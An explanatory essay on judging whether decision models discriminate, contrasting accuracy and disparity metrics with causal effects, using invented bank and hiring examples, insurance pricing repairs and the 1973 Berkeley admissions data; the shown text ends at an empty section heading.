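# Causal effects versus predictive accuracy in judging whether a decision model discriminates

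## Accuracy, disparity metrics and causal effects

Banks, employers and courts use decision models, computer programs that turn a person's data into a decision about a loan, a job or release from jail. Law and ethics forbid basing some of these decisions on a protected attribute, such as race, sex or age. One way to check a model for this is to compare groups on their recorded predictions, decisions and outcomes, which gives accuracy figures and a set of disparity metrics. The other is a causal audit, which estimates how a decision would change if the attribute, or a signal of it such as the name on an application, were different.

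In a hypothetical case, a bank's model rejects a loan application from Marta, who is 28 and has gaps in her employment history. A statistician can use the bank's files to check how well the model predicts who will repay. But the files don't record whether the model would have rejected Marta had she been a man, because that never happened.

### Metrics from recorded outcomes

Suppose the bank tested its model by spending a year lending to all applicants, 100 women and 100 men, and recording who repaid. The model gives each applicant a score S, its estimate of the probability that they will repay. The decision D is a loan if the score is at or above a threshold of 0.5 and a refusal if it is below. For simplicity, the score takes only two values.

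| Score, decision and outcome | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.8 (loan), repaid | 32 | 48 |
| Score 0.8 (loan), defaulted | 8 | 12 |
| Score 0.3 (refusal), repaid | 18 | 12 |
| Score 0.3 (refusal), defaulted | 42 | 28 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of applicants for whom the decision matches the outcome, meaning a loan for someone who repays or a refusal for someone who defaults. The rule is right about 74 women and 76 men, so its accuracy is 75 per cent.

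The statistical parity gap is the difference between the groups' rates of favourable decisions. The rule approves 60 men in 100 and 40 women in 100, a gap of 20 percentage points. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives 0.67, below the four-fifths (0.8) used as a rough threshold in the American legal literature on disparate impact. Disparate impact refers to neutral practices that harm one group more without sufficient justification. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object to equal approval rates as a standard for two reasons. A bank could meet the standard by approving equal percentages of men and women but choosing creditworthy men and uncreditworthy women. The standard also rules out even a perfect predictor when the groups repay at different rates.

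Calibration requires that people with the same score repay at the same rate in every group. Here it holds exactly. Among those who score 0.8, 32 of 40 women and 48 of 60 men repay, or 80 per cent of each group. Among those who score 0.3, 30 per cent of each group repay.

Equalised odds, the criterion that Hardt and colleagues propose, compares groups among people with the same outcome. The rule must approve the same share of each group among people who repay (the true positive rate) and among people who default (the false positive rate). The bank's rule fails both conditions. It approves 32 of the 50 women who repay (64 per cent) and 48 of the 60 men who repay (80 per cent), and its false positive rates are 16 per cent for women and 30 per cent for men. A perfect predictor would pass, which is much of the criterion's appeal. A weaker version, equal opportunity, compares only the true positive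 rates. The bank's score is calibrated, and when prediction is imperfect, calibration conflicts with equalised odds whenever the groups' outcome rates differ. The dispute over the COMPAS risk score made this conflict widely known.

### One table, several mechanisms

Marta's bank has a model that is right three times in four and perfectly calibrated, but fails two other standards. It is still unclear whether sex influenced any decision. To see why, imagine two more banks. Northern Bank approves only applicants with an unbroken employment history, which 60 of its 100 male applicants and 40 of its 100 female applicants have. Southern Bank ignores employment. It ranks men and women separately, on details unrelated to sex, and approves the top 60 men and the top 40 women. If 80 per cent of approved applicants and 30 per cent of refused applicants of each sex would repay at both banks, both produce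 the table above, and every metric is the same. Yet Southern directly applies a different standard to women, while sex affects Northern's decisions only through its effect on applicants' employment histories.

Hardt and colleagues prove a general result of this kind about their own criterion. They call a test oblivious if it uses only the joint statistics of outcome, attribute and score, as every metric above does. They then construct two scenarios. In the first, the attribute is correlated with the outcome, and a second feature, say a driving record, is related to the attribute only through the outcome. The best predictor adds the attribute to the driving record, which looks like profiling. In the second, income alone determines the chance of repayment and is correlated with the attribute, and the best predictor is income. With suitable numbers, the outcome, the attribute and the best score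 have the same joint distribution in both scenarios, so no oblivious test can tell them apart. Access to the features hardly helps either without causal assumptions, which Hardt and colleagues had set out to avoid.

More data does not solve this problem. Associations can establish that a disparity exists and how large it is, but not why it exists. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) make this point about statistical measures in general in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, and Suk (2026) repeats it for educational testing in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*.

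### Graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

The missing ingredient is a model of how the data came about. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from one to another wherever the first may directly influence the second. Plečko and Bareinboim group the variables into a template that they call the standard fairness model. In the notation used here, with D for the decision, the links between the attribute and the decision are these:

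X → D

X → W → D

X ↔ Z → D

X is the protected attribute. W stands for the mediators, variables that the attribute influences and that in turn influence the decision, such as employment history. Z stands for the confounders, which are associated with the attribute but not caused by it. Age is a confounder here because the men who apply to Marta's bank are older on average than the women, but being male does not cause them to be older. The two-headed arrow marks a link whose source lies outside the model. Confounders may also influence mediators (Z → W). The outcome Y, repayment, comes after all of these variables and normally after the decision too, because only applicants who receive a loan can repay it.

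An analyst assumes more by leaving an arrow out of a causal diagram than by drawing one, because a missing arrow rules out an influence, while a drawn arrow only allows for it.

A structural equation goes further and states how a variable gets its value. For Marta's bank, let X be 0 for a woman and 1 for a man, let W be 1 for an unbroken employment history, and let Z be 1 for applicants over 40, who make up 30 per cent of the women and 50 per cent of the men. Then suppose:

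W = 1 if U_W < 0.4 + 0.2X

D = 1 if U_D < 0.14 + 0.06X + 0.5W + 0.2Z

The U terms stand for everything else about a person. They range from 0 to 1, with low values favourable and all values equally likely for both sexes. The equations give an approval rate of 0.14 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.40 for women and 0.60 for men. The table above also describes this third bank.

An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone. For example, setting X to "man" for everybody changes W and D wherever they depend on X, but leaves Z unchanged. A counterfactual applies the same operation to a particular person we already know something about. We use those facts to work out what her U terms could have been, then change X and run the equations again.

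Marta is a woman under 40 with gaps in her history, and the bank refused her a loan, so her U_D is at least 0.14. Changing her sex in the decision equation alone raises the cut-off from 0.14 to 0.20. She then gets the loan only if her U_D lies between those values, which has a probability of 0.06 / 0.86, or 7 per cent. But as a man she might not have had the gaps. Her U_W is at least 0.4 and the male cut-off is 0.6, so the probability that she would have had no gaps is 0.2 / 0.6, or one third. Letting her history change along with her sex raises the probability that she gets the loan to 26 per cent. Her chance of getting the loan "had she been a man" therefore depends on which meaning we give that phrase.

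These figures depend entirely on equations that nobody has outside an invented case. Plečko and Bareinboim cite a theorem that counterfactual distributions can almost never be recovered from observed data without assumptions. An older worry, which Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) recall in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* under the slogan "no causation without manipulation", is that it is far from clear what it would mean to change a person's race or sex. Researchers sometimes get round this by changing what the decision-maker perceives, such as the name on a job application. That experiment is well defined, but it measures the effect of the signal and leaves out any effect the attribute had on the applicant's life before she applied.

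### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, split the observed gap between two groups by the paths in the causal graph. The direct effect is how much the decision changes when the attribute changes but the mediators keep their original values. The indirect effect is the attribute's effect through the mediators. The spurious effect is the part of the gap that comes from common causes of the attribute and the decision. *Fair Enough?* (2023) describes spurious effects as causally before the attribute, and direct and indirect effects as causally after it.

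The split is easiest to follow in steps from the women's approval rate to the men's. Here x₀ means woman and x₁ means man. D(x₁) is the decision after an intervention that sets sex to "man", and D(x₁, W(x₀)) is the decision if sex is "man" but employment history, W, stays at what it would have been for a woman.

| Group and setting | Expression | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Women as they are | P(D(x₀) given x₀) | 0.40 |
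| Women, with "man" in the decision equation only | P(D(x₁, W(x₀)) given x₀) | 0.46 |
| Women, with "man" in every equation | P(D(x₁) given x₀) | 0.56 |
| Men as they are | P(D(x₁) given x₁) | 0.60 |

In symbols, with the arrow showing the direction of the change:

DE(x₀→x₁) = P(D(x₁, W(x₀)) given x₀) − P(D(x₀) given x₀) = 0.46 − 0.40 = 0.06

IE(x₁→x₀) = P(D(x₁, W(x₀)) given x₀) − P(D(x₁) given x₀) = 0.46 − 0.56 = −0.10

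SE(x₁→x₀) = P(D(x₁) given x₀) − P(D(x₁) given x₁) = 0.56 − 0.60 = −0.04

Gap = DE(x₀→x₁) − IE(x₁→x₀) − SE(x₁→x₀) = 0.06 + 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.20

The formula subtracts the indirect and spurious effects because it measures them in the reverse direction, from man to woman. A disadvantage for women therefore appears as a negative number, and subtracting it adds to the gap. In a linear model, one can instead measure all three effects forwards, and Zhang and Bareinboim show that they then sum to the gap. Forward effects may not sum to the gap once the influence of sex on a decision depends on the person's history or age. The formula with mixed directions always gives the full gap, because each comparison starts where the previous one ended.

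Zhang and Bareinboim write x₀ for the advantaged group, whereas the admissions and hiring examples in *Causal Fairness Analysis* use x₀ for women and x₁ for men. The same disadvantage can therefore have opposite signs under the two conventions, so readers also have to check which group each label denotes.

The formula is useful where the gap misleads. Zhang and Bareinboim describe a hypothetical lawsuit over religion in hiring. The company hires everyone with higher education and nobody else, but education discourages religious participation in that society, so the court sees a gap of 100 points between non-believers and believers. The whole gap is spurious, and the causal measures then in use, which cover only the paths that lead out of the attribute, are statistically zero. Nor does a gap of zero show that a decision rule is free of discrimination. In a second simulation, the gap is under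 one point because a direct effect of −81 points and an indirect effect of −80 points cancel in the subtraction.

A decision model can also discriminate when its average direct effect is zero. In a hiring example from *Causal Fairness Analysis*, being a woman directly lowers the chance of getting a job by 20 percentage points among younger applicants and raises it by 20 points among older ones. Half the applicants are young, so the average effect is zero. But the women who applied tend to be younger, and among them the direct effect is a loss of 3.6 points. This is a good reason to estimate effects for subgroups rather than rely on a single average, though effects for narrower groups are harder to establish from the available data.

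### The attribute's effect and the decision's effect

The discussion so far has been about how the decision depends on the attribute. People often confuse this with a different causal question, which is how the outcome depends on the decision. Nilforoshan and colleagues use this difference to classify causal definitions of fairness, with college admissions as their example. Y(1) is whether an applicant would graduate if the college admitted her, and Y(0) is whether she would graduate if it rejected her. Y(0) may well be "yes", since she can study elsewhere. Y(1) and Y(0) are called potential outcomes, and we can observe only one of them for any applicant.

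Counterfactual equalised odds uses potential outcomes instead of recorded ones. Among applicants who would graduate if admitted, the college must admit the same share of each race, and likewise among those who would not. This criterion compares applicants by their actual race. Counterfactual fairness does not use the outcome Y, and instead requires that, among applicants with the same observed data, the admission rate would stay the same if their race, and its effects on their schooling and test scores, had been different.

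A rule can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a bank could foresee perfectly who would repay and lent only to those people. It would satisfy counterfactual equalised odds, since it would approve everyone who would repay, of either sex, and nobody else. But if being a woman lowers wages and low wages lead to default, its decisions would still depend on sex. A lottery passes both tests, as Nilforoshan and colleagues observe, but few lenders would want to use one. The names of the criteria are also easy to confuse. In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) warn that their "causal predictive parity", which concerns changes to the attribute, is very different from an earlier "counterfactual predictive parity", which concerns changes to the decision.

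### What each judgement requires

An outsider can compute accuracy and the disparity metrics from two or three columns of data, without seeing the model. The statistical parity gap needs the attribute and decision; accuracy needs the decision and outcome; calibration and equalised odds need the attribute, the outcome, and the score or decision. The outcome column is usually incomplete, because a bank normally learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Marta's bank avoided this by lending to everyone for a year, which few banks would do.

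*Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) replaces the question of whether a decision is discriminatory with whether the protected attribute has a causal effect on it, and notes that settling this generally takes an experiment. An auditor with access to the model can easily do part of that experiment by changing the entry for sex, leaving the rest of the file alone and running the model again. This isolates the direct effect of sex on the decision. It does not show how a person's employment history would have differed if their sex had been different, which depends on society rather than the software.

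Without an experiment the auditor needs columns for the mediators and confounders, and a graph that makes the effects computable from the data, a property known as identification. If the standard fairness model is right and no hidden cause links its variables, the direct effect for women becomes a sum of ordinary conditional probabilities:

DE(x₀→x₁) = Σ [P(D given x₁, w, z) − P(D given x₀, w, z)] × P(w given x₀, z) × P(z given x₀)

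The sum runs over all values w and z. Analysts compare men and women of the same age group and employment history, then average the differences, weighting each by the proportion of women with that age and history. Zhang and Bareinboim give similar formulas for the indirect and spurious effects. If there is a hidden common cause, the calculation is invalid, but analysts can calculate bounds instead of a single number. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) examines the same three effects for race and a recidivism score.

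Even a perfect estimate of an effect does not settle whether the effect is morally objectionable. Suk considers an exam question that one group answers correctly less often. If group membership affected pupils' ability and ability affected the answer, that route is permissible because the exam is meant to measure ability. Only a direct path from group to answer makes the question unfair. In other cases, a direct effect may be welcome. Nilforoshan and colleagues mention a college that deliberately considers race under an affirmative action policy while guarding against cultural bias in test scores. A spurious effect can also be objectionable. Zhang and Bareinboim count redlining, the refusal of services to whole districts that differ in racial makeup, among the disparities that can arise through confounders. Location then serves as a proxy, a variable that stands in for the protected attribute.

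At Marta's bank, the hard case is the 10 points that run through employment history, because the bank can reply that employment gaps predict default. *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) applies a stricter standard, under which an unjustified link makes every outcome downstream of it unfair. If gender bias lowers women's research productivity, and universities then appoint on productivity alone, the appointments are an unfair outcome of gender even though productivity is a justified criterion. The outcome does seem unfair, but it is less obvious that the university has acted unfairly. Much of the disagreement about mediators is over whether to judge the outcome or the decision-maker.

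Suppose the bank may use employment history. Plečko and Bareinboim argue that the effect of sex on the prediction along a permitted path should equal its effect on the real outcome along that same path. If differences in employment history lower women's repayment rate by five points, they may also lower women's predicted rate by five points, but not by ten. With no path permitted, this requirement leads to statistical parity. With every path permitted, it leads to predictive parity, the family of conditions that includes calibration. On this view, choosing between the two metrics means choosing which paths to permit. However, the requirement is only as good as the outcome it refers to. Repayment is a fact about the borrower, but in hiring, the label (the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict) is often just an earlier manager's decision.

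## A hiring model trained on past decisions

A company has years of hiring records and wants software to screen its next applicants. Each record lists an applicant's sex, some facts about their career, and whether a manager hired them. The manager's decision is the label, Y, so a model's accuracy is how often its predictions match the decisions of the managers, some of whom may have preferred men. A sufficiently accurate model will make no use of sex only if sex made no difference to the managers' decisions.

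### Effects that an accurate score inherits

Suppose the file contains an experience rating, W. Women's ratings range evenly from 0 to 1 and men's from 0.1 to 1.1, because in this invented company being a man adds 0.1 to a person's rating. Half the applicants are men, and there are no confounders. The managers hired by this equation, in the same notation as for Marta's bank:

Y = 1 if U_Y < 0.1 + 0.05X + 0.5W

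They hired 35 per cent of the women and 45 per cent of the men. Five percentage points of the gap are a direct effect of sex, and the other five come from men's higher ratings.

The best score, meaning the one with the smallest average squared error, is the share of past applicants of the same sex and rating whom the managers hired:

S = 0.1 + 0.05x + 0.5w

A man with a rating of 0.6 therefore scores 0.45, while a woman with the same rating scores 0.40. Giving both of them 0.425 would remove the direct effect but fit the records worse, because the managers hired men with that rating more often than women with it. The best score is also perfectly calibrated. Among people who score 0.45, the managers hired 45 per cent of the women and 45 per cent of the men, although the women needed a higher rating to get that score.

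Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) prove the general result in *Mind the Gap*. If the standard fairness model is right, including its assumption that no hidden cause links the variables, the best probability score has exactly the same direct, indirect and spurious effects as the outcome it predicts.

1. The best score is a fixed function of the recorded variables. S(x, z, w) is the average of Y among people with those values.
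2. Since no hidden cause links X, Z or W to Y, this recorded average equals the average Y we would get by setting the three variables to x, z and w ourselves.
3. Now take a counterfactual scenario, such as women with "man" in the hiring equation and their own ratings. The average in that scenario is a weighted average over the values of z and w, and the weights are the shares of people who would have each combination. Those shares depend on how the mediators arise from sex and the confounders. This happens before anyone hires or computes a score, so the weights are the same for S and for Y.
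4. Equal values with equal weights give equal averages:

E[S(x, W(x′)) given x″] = E[Y(x, W(x′)) given x″]

Each of the three effects is a difference between two such averages, so it is the same for the score as for the outcome.

The second step is the vulnerable one, because the theorem applies to a company whose records contain everything relevant that sex is linked to, and few companies could promise that. Suppose men applied mostly to a branch with more vacancies, and the file does not record the branch. The managers at each branch might have ignored sex entirely, yet the best score would still add points for being a man, because men in the file succeeded more often at every rating. A spurious effect in the past decisions would then become a direct effect in the software.

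### What a threshold adds

The company has to turn each score into a yes or no. The decision rule that agrees most often with the managers is to say yes whenever the score is at least 0.5.

The smallest example in *Mind the Gap* has no mediators. The managers hired 49 per cent of women and 51 per cent of men, and the file records only each applicant's sex. The best score is therefore 0.49 for every woman and 0.51 for every man. The most accurate yes-or-no rule hires every man and no woman, which agrees with 51 per cent of the past decisions but widens the gap from 2 points to 100. Hiring at random, with each person's score as the probability, would keep the gap at 2 points and agree with the managers 50 per cent of the time, just 1 point less.

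The same arithmetic appears in an earlier paper, *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2017), which showed that the gap in a classifier's predictions equals the gap in its training data plus a term called error bias. A group's net error is the share of its members wrongly accepted minus the share wrongly refused, and the error bias is the difference between the two groups' net errors. In the example, the rule wrongly accepts 49 per cent of men and wrongly refuses 49 per cent of women, so the error bias is 49 − (−49) = 98 points.

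Cleaning the training data therefore doesn't guarantee predictions free of discrimination. Zhang and colleagues tested this on simulated data modelled on American census records, in which sex had a 13-point effect on income. They altered the income labels until the gap in the training data had almost vanished, then trained a decision tree on the altered data. Its predictions still had a gap of 6 to 7 points. Randomly flipping some predictions to offset the error bias brought the gap below 2 points. When they had cleaned the data by altering the other attributes instead of the labels, the same correction left a gap of 9 to 11 points, because the model was applied to new people whose attributes had not been altered.

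Plečko and Bareinboim go further by splitting the added disparity according to causal path. They define the margin complement, M, as the difference between a person's decision and their score:

M = D − S

The threshold turns a man's score of 0.51 into a decision of 1 and a woman's score of 0.49 into a decision of 0, so their margin complements are 0.49 and −0.49. Since the decision D equals the score S plus the margin complement M for every person in every scenario, each effect of sex on D is the sum of its effects on S and M. By the theorem above, the effect on S comes from the past decisions, while the threshold introduces the effect on M.

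In the company with experience ratings, this works along two paths at once. At a threshold of 0.5, a woman needs a rating of 0.8 and a man needs 0.7.

| Group and setting | Average score | Share hired | Average M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women as they are | 0.35 | 0.20 | −0.15 |
| Women, with "man" in the score only | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Men as they are | 0.45 | 0.40 | −0.05 |

The change from the first row of the table to the second is the direct effect, and the change from the second to the third is the indirect effect. With no confounders, women entered as "man" in every equation would look exactly like the men. The threshold turns a score gap of 10 points (5 direct and 5 through ratings) into a decision gap of 20 points (10 direct and 10 through ratings).

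The factor of two comes from how closely the applicants' scores are spaced. Each 0.1 of rating adds 0.05 to the score, so the 0.05 bonus for being a man lowers a man's required rating by 0.1, and a tenth of the women have ratings between 0.7 and 0.8. In general, let α be the score bonus for being a man, β the weight on the rating, and λ the amount by which men's ratings are higher. When β is below 1, the direct effect grows from α to α/β and the indirect effect from λβ to λ.

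Plečko and Bareinboim give this example with a mediator that takes only two values, whether the applicant has a PhD, but their formula for the gap, α/β + λ, also holds for a continuous mediator like the rating. Suppose the weights are the same, and half the women and 60 per cent of the men have PhDs. Women score 0.60 with a PhD and 0.10 without one, and men score 0.65 and 0.15. A threshold of 0.5 hires everyone with a PhD and nobody without one. The direct effect on decisions is then zero, even though the score still contains a 5-point bonus for men, and the indirect effect is 10 points, double the 5 points in the score. If the company has few vacancies and raises the threshold to 0.62, it hires every man with a PhD and no women, and the direct effect on decisions becomes 50 points. An audit of the decisions at one threshold can therefore miss a direct effect that appears at another.

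This raises a legal question that courts applying older doctrine had little reason to ask. An employer accused of disparate impact can argue business necessity, roughly that the practice matters for the job. Suppose a court accepts the experience rating on this ground. Plečko and Bareinboim distinguish two things the court might mean. Under weak necessity, the company may pass on the 5-point effect that ratings had on past hiring but may not increase it, so the effect on M along that path must be zero. Under strong necessity, the company may pass on the 5 points and whatever the threshold adds. If the court rejects the path altogether, the effects on both S and M must be zero.

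Strong necessity seems hard to defend in this example, because the extra 5 points do not come from any effect that experience had in the past. But under weak necessity, managers who want a fixed cut-off because it is simple and treats equal scores equally may have to give it up.

The effect also seems to appear in real data. Besides the court records covered in the section on COMPAS, Plečko and Bareinboim analyse 2018 US census data on government employees. They imagine a department that pays a signing bonus to anyone whose predicted probability of earning over $50,000 exceeds one half. They find that sex has a direct effect on earnings in men's favour, and that the threshold adds significantly to it. The threshold's contribution to the indirect effect is not significant. These estimates depend on the assumed causal graph, which treats age, race and nationality as confounders and family status,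 education and work as mediators.

### Why deleting sex from the file fails

One remedy is to delete the column for sex and train the model on what remains. The inheritance theorem then no longer applies, because it concerns a score that uses X. The result can be worse than inheritance in one respect, because the model may use a causal path that the managers never used.

Suppose that the managers hired 45 per cent of women and 55 per cent of men, and that the file also records membership of a sports club. The managers took no notice of the club: members and non-members of the same sex had equal chances. But 80 per cent of the men belong to it and only 20 per cent of the women. With equal numbers of each sex, 80 per cent of members are men, so the best score without X is:

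Members: 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.53

Others: 0.2 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.47

At a threshold of 0.5, the company hires every member and nobody else. It therefore hires 80 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women, a gap of 60 points, compared with 10 under the managers. Keeping sex in the model would have produced a gap of 100 points. But anyone who checked only the scores would think that deleting sex from the model had worked very well, because the average score gap between men and women falls from 10 points to 3.6.

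The way sex affects the decision has also changed. In the managers' decisions, the whole gap was a direct effect of sex. The new rule has no entry for sex, so sex has no direct effect on its decisions, and an auditor cannot look for one by changing an applicant's recorded sex. The whole 60-point gap now comes from the effect of sex on club membership, which the rule uses as a proxy for sex even though it had no effect on past hiring.

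Economists call this mechanism omitted-variable bias. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) applies the standard formula to risk scores. When a linear model leaves out the protected attribute, the weight on another variable becomes its proper weight plus a proxy term, which is the attribute's weight multiplied by the strength of the link between the attribute and that variable. In the club example, the club's proper weight is 0, the weight on being a man is 0.10, and the share of men is 60 percentage points higher among members than among others. The club's weight is therefore 0 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06, which equals the difference between 0.53 and 0.47.

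Most proxies also have some legitimate predictive value, so only part of their weight comes from their correlation with the protected trait. Yang and Dobbie illustrate this with 100 hypothetical defendants, half of them Black and half white. A criminal record is more common among the Black defendants (80 per cent against 30 per cent), and both race and a record predict failure to appear in court. A record adds 54.1 percentage points to the predicted risk when the model includes race and 70.7 when it doesn't. The extra 16.6 points apply to everyone with a record, including white defendants, but more Black defendants have one.

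More flexible models do the same thing. In *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) simulated 100,000 health insurance customers, with women making up 80 per cent of the smokers. Some of the claims were for childbirth, which smoking did not affect. Neural networks trained without the customers' sex still predicted higher childbirth costs for smokers. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes the general pattern as reconstructing a forbidden attribute from neutral features.

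Deleting proxies one at a time is unlikely to work because there are so many that removing them all would leave almost nothing to predict with. In New York pretrial data, Yang and Dobbie found that every input they considered was significantly correlated with race, including age, current charge and prior convictions.

### Fitting with sex and then averaging over it

A better repair is to put sex back into the model when fitting it, so that sex gets its own weight and doesn't distort the weights of the other variables. The company then scores each applicant twice, once as a woman and once as a man, and averages the two scores using the same proportions for everybody, so an applicant's actual sex is not used to score them.

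Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a method of this kind for removing proxy effects. Lindholm and colleagues describe that procedure as essentially the same as their own, for which they supply a probabilistic justification. The difference from deletion lies in a single term:

Sex deleted: S(w) = Σ P(Y given x, w) × P(x given w)

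Sex averaged out: S(w) = Σ P(Y given x, w) × P(x)

Both sums run over the values of x. Deletion weights the two predictions by how likely a person with characteristics w is to be a man or a woman, so the score includes a guess at the person's sex. Averaging uses the overall shares of men and women, which are the same whatever w is. Club members and non-members now both score 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.50, so membership no longer affects the score. The company cannot use this score to rank anybody, which is the right result because these records contained no information about hiring except a preference for men.

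A small insurance example from Lindholm and colleagues shows how the repair affects a variable that does matter. The example has 589 customers, 45 per cent of them women, and its figures are expected claims per customer.

| | Women | Men | Sex deleted | Sex averaged out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 0.241 | 0.167 | 0.229 | 0.200 |
| Non-smokers | 0.214 | 0.159 | 0.176 | 0.184 |

In this portfolio, 85 per cent of smokers are women, and women claim more often than men. Deleting sex therefore raises smokers' premiums because most of them are women, and smoking appears to add 0.053 claims. After averaging, smoking adds 0.016, which lies between its effect among men and its effect among women. If most smokers were men, deleting sex would instead understate the effect of smoking, and averaging would raise smokers' premiums.

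Lindholm and colleagues also give the formula a causal reading. If sex influences smoking and claims, smoking influences claims, and there is no hidden confounding, the averaged score is the expected number of claims after an intervention that sets a customer's smoking status. This separates smoking's effect on claims from what smoking indicates about the customer's sex. They stress that even if these assumptions are wrong, the averaged score contains no inference from smoking to sex, though one can no longer call it a causal effect.

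The first stage of the repair also works as a test, in which an analyst fits the model with and without the protected attribute and checks which weights change. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) treats such a change as direct evidence that a variable is acting as a proxy, and suggests that insurers could use the comparison to meet New York's rules on proxies.

### What the repair costs and what it leaves

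In the club example, the rule that uses sex agrees with 55 per cent of the managers' decisions, the rule without sex agrees with 53 per cent, and the repaired score does no better than a coin toss. All of the lost accuracy had come from reproducing the managers' preference for men, so it is odd to call the loss a drawback.

The repair loses much less accuracy when the file contains useful information. At the company with experience ratings, the averaged score is 0.125 + 0.5w, so everyone now needs a rating of 0.75. The original rule agreed with 65 per cent of past decisions, and the repaired one agrees with 64.9 per cent. Decisions change only for women rated between 0.75 and 0.8 and men rated between 0.7 and 0.75, and the managers were almost evenly divided about them. If the company had also banned ratings because they are correlated with sex, every applicant would have scored 0.40, the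 rule would have hired nobody, and agreement would have dropped to 60 per cent. Pope and Sydnor emphasise that their method keeps more predictive accuracy than a ban on the contentious variables.

The New York data support the same conclusion. In 264,379 cases of Black and white men released before trial, Yang and Dobbie's model with race explained 4.5 per cent of the variation in failure to appear, and their model without race explained 4.3 per cent. Their published figures imply that a score with race averaged out would also explain about 4.3 per cent. The proxy effects were small too. Leaving out race changed the weight for a drink-driving charge the most, from a 6.4-point reduction in predicted risk to a 7.2-point reduction. Neither model predicted well, so removing race could not have reduced accuracy by much.

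An insurer's label is a real claim rather than somebody's opinion, and lost accuracy can mean lost money. In the smoking example, the repaired prices would cover 110.77 claims when customers made 112. Lindholm and colleagues close that shortfall by giving women a weight of 48.3 per cent in the average instead of their actual 44.8 per cent. This is legitimate because the same weights still apply to everyone. They also warn of adverse selection, in which customers who pay more than their risk justifies leave and those who pay less stay.

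Two practical requirements are harder to avoid. The company must have data on the protected attribute to stop using it, and employers often know an applicant's sex but seldom their religion or sexual orientation. The 2025 paper on privatised attributes extends the method to insurers that have such data only in a privacy-protected form. The company also needs men and women with comparable records. No man has a degree from a women's college, for example, so the data cannot show how managers would have treated a man with one. If the file includes that qualification, the company has to drop the variable or assume an answer. The experience ratings have a milder version of this problem, since no woman has a rating above 1.

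The repair also leaves in place every indirect effect that runs through a variable with real weight. With a single required rating of 0.75, the company hires 25 per cent of the women and 35 per cent of the men. The direct effect is gone, but the effect through ratings is still 10 points, and half of it still comes from the threshold. If men have higher ratings because earlier managers gave them the better assignments, the repaired model preserves that advantage. Lindholm and colleagues say their adjustment does not try to correct historical or current injustices. Removing an indirect path altogether reduces accuracy more, as the law school case below shows. Among Yang and Dobbie's hypothetical defendants, the gap in average predicted risk between Black and white defendants falls from 60 points with race in the score to about 35 with race deleted and 27 with race averaged out. The remaining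 27 points come entirely from criminal records.

The repaired score does not satisfy the usual disparity metrics either. In *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022), Lindholm, Richman and colleagues describe a model whose natural price fails all three of the most popular group fairness criteria, a result they call puzzling. The hiring company's repaired rule likewise hires men and women at different rates, and among the people whom managers had hired, it selects 48 per cent of the men and 38 per cent of the women. The repaired score is also no longer calibrated, because managers hired 45 per cent of the men who now score 0.425 but 40 per cent of the women with that score. An auditor who relied on calibration would therefore prefer the original score, which gives men a 5-point bonus.

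## Graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973

The managers in the hiring example preferred men by assumption. With real records, nobody knows in advance whether the decision-makers had such a preference. The best-known attempt to find out concerns graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, for autumn 1973. Faculty committees in each department chose the students without using a model, and some people alleged that the process was biased against women.

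*Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975) examined 12,763 applications to 101 departments. The university admitted 44 per cent of the 8,442 men and 35 per cent of the 4,321 women who applied. It admitted 277 fewer women than expected if both sexes had had the same chance of admission, a shortfall far too large to be due to luck.

Departments make the admissions decisions, so the next step was to find which ones were responsible. Sixteen departments had no female applicants or rejected nobody. Of the other 85, four had admitted significantly fewer women than expected (26 fewer in total), and six had admitted significantly fewer men than expected (64 fewer in total). The four departments that admitted too few women therefore accounted for only a small part of the overall shortfall of 277 women.

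### The reversal in two departments

The explanation is that women tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants. The University of Pennsylvania's teaching page *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* reproduces a textbook table of the six largest departments, which received over a third of all applications.

| Department | Women admitted | Men admitted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 82% of 108 | 62% of 825 |
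| B | 68% of 25 | 63% of 560 |
| C | 34% of 593 | 37% of 325 |
| D | 35% of 375 | 33% of 417 |
| E | 24% of 393 | 28% of 191 |
| F | 7% of 341 | 6% of 373 |
| All six | 30% of 1,835 | 45% of 2,691 |

Departments A and F are enough to produce the reversal. Women did better than men in both. But of the men who applied to one of the two, 69 per cent chose A, which was easy to enter, while 76 per cent of the women chose F, which was very hard. The combined admission rates are therefore:

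Men: 0.69 × 62% + 0.31 × 6% = 45%

Women: 0.24 × 82% + 0.76 × 7% = 25%

Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds in every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are combined. The reversal is possible because each sex's overall admission rate is an average of its departmental rates, weighted by how many of its applicants chose each department, and men and women chose departments in different proportions. If both sexes had applied to the six departments in the same proportions as applicants overall, the admission rates would have been 39 per cent for men and 43 per cent for women, according to the University of Pennsylvania page.

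Bickel and colleagues did a similar calculation for the whole campus. They multiplied the number of women applying to each department by that department's overall admission rate and added up the results, which gave 1,433 expected admissions. The university admitted 1,493 women, 60 more than expected. In the four previous years, the difference had ranged from 4 fewer than expected to 25 more, which is well within chance. Bickel and colleagues concluded that the committees seemed "quite fair on the whole".

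### A model trained on the committees' decisions

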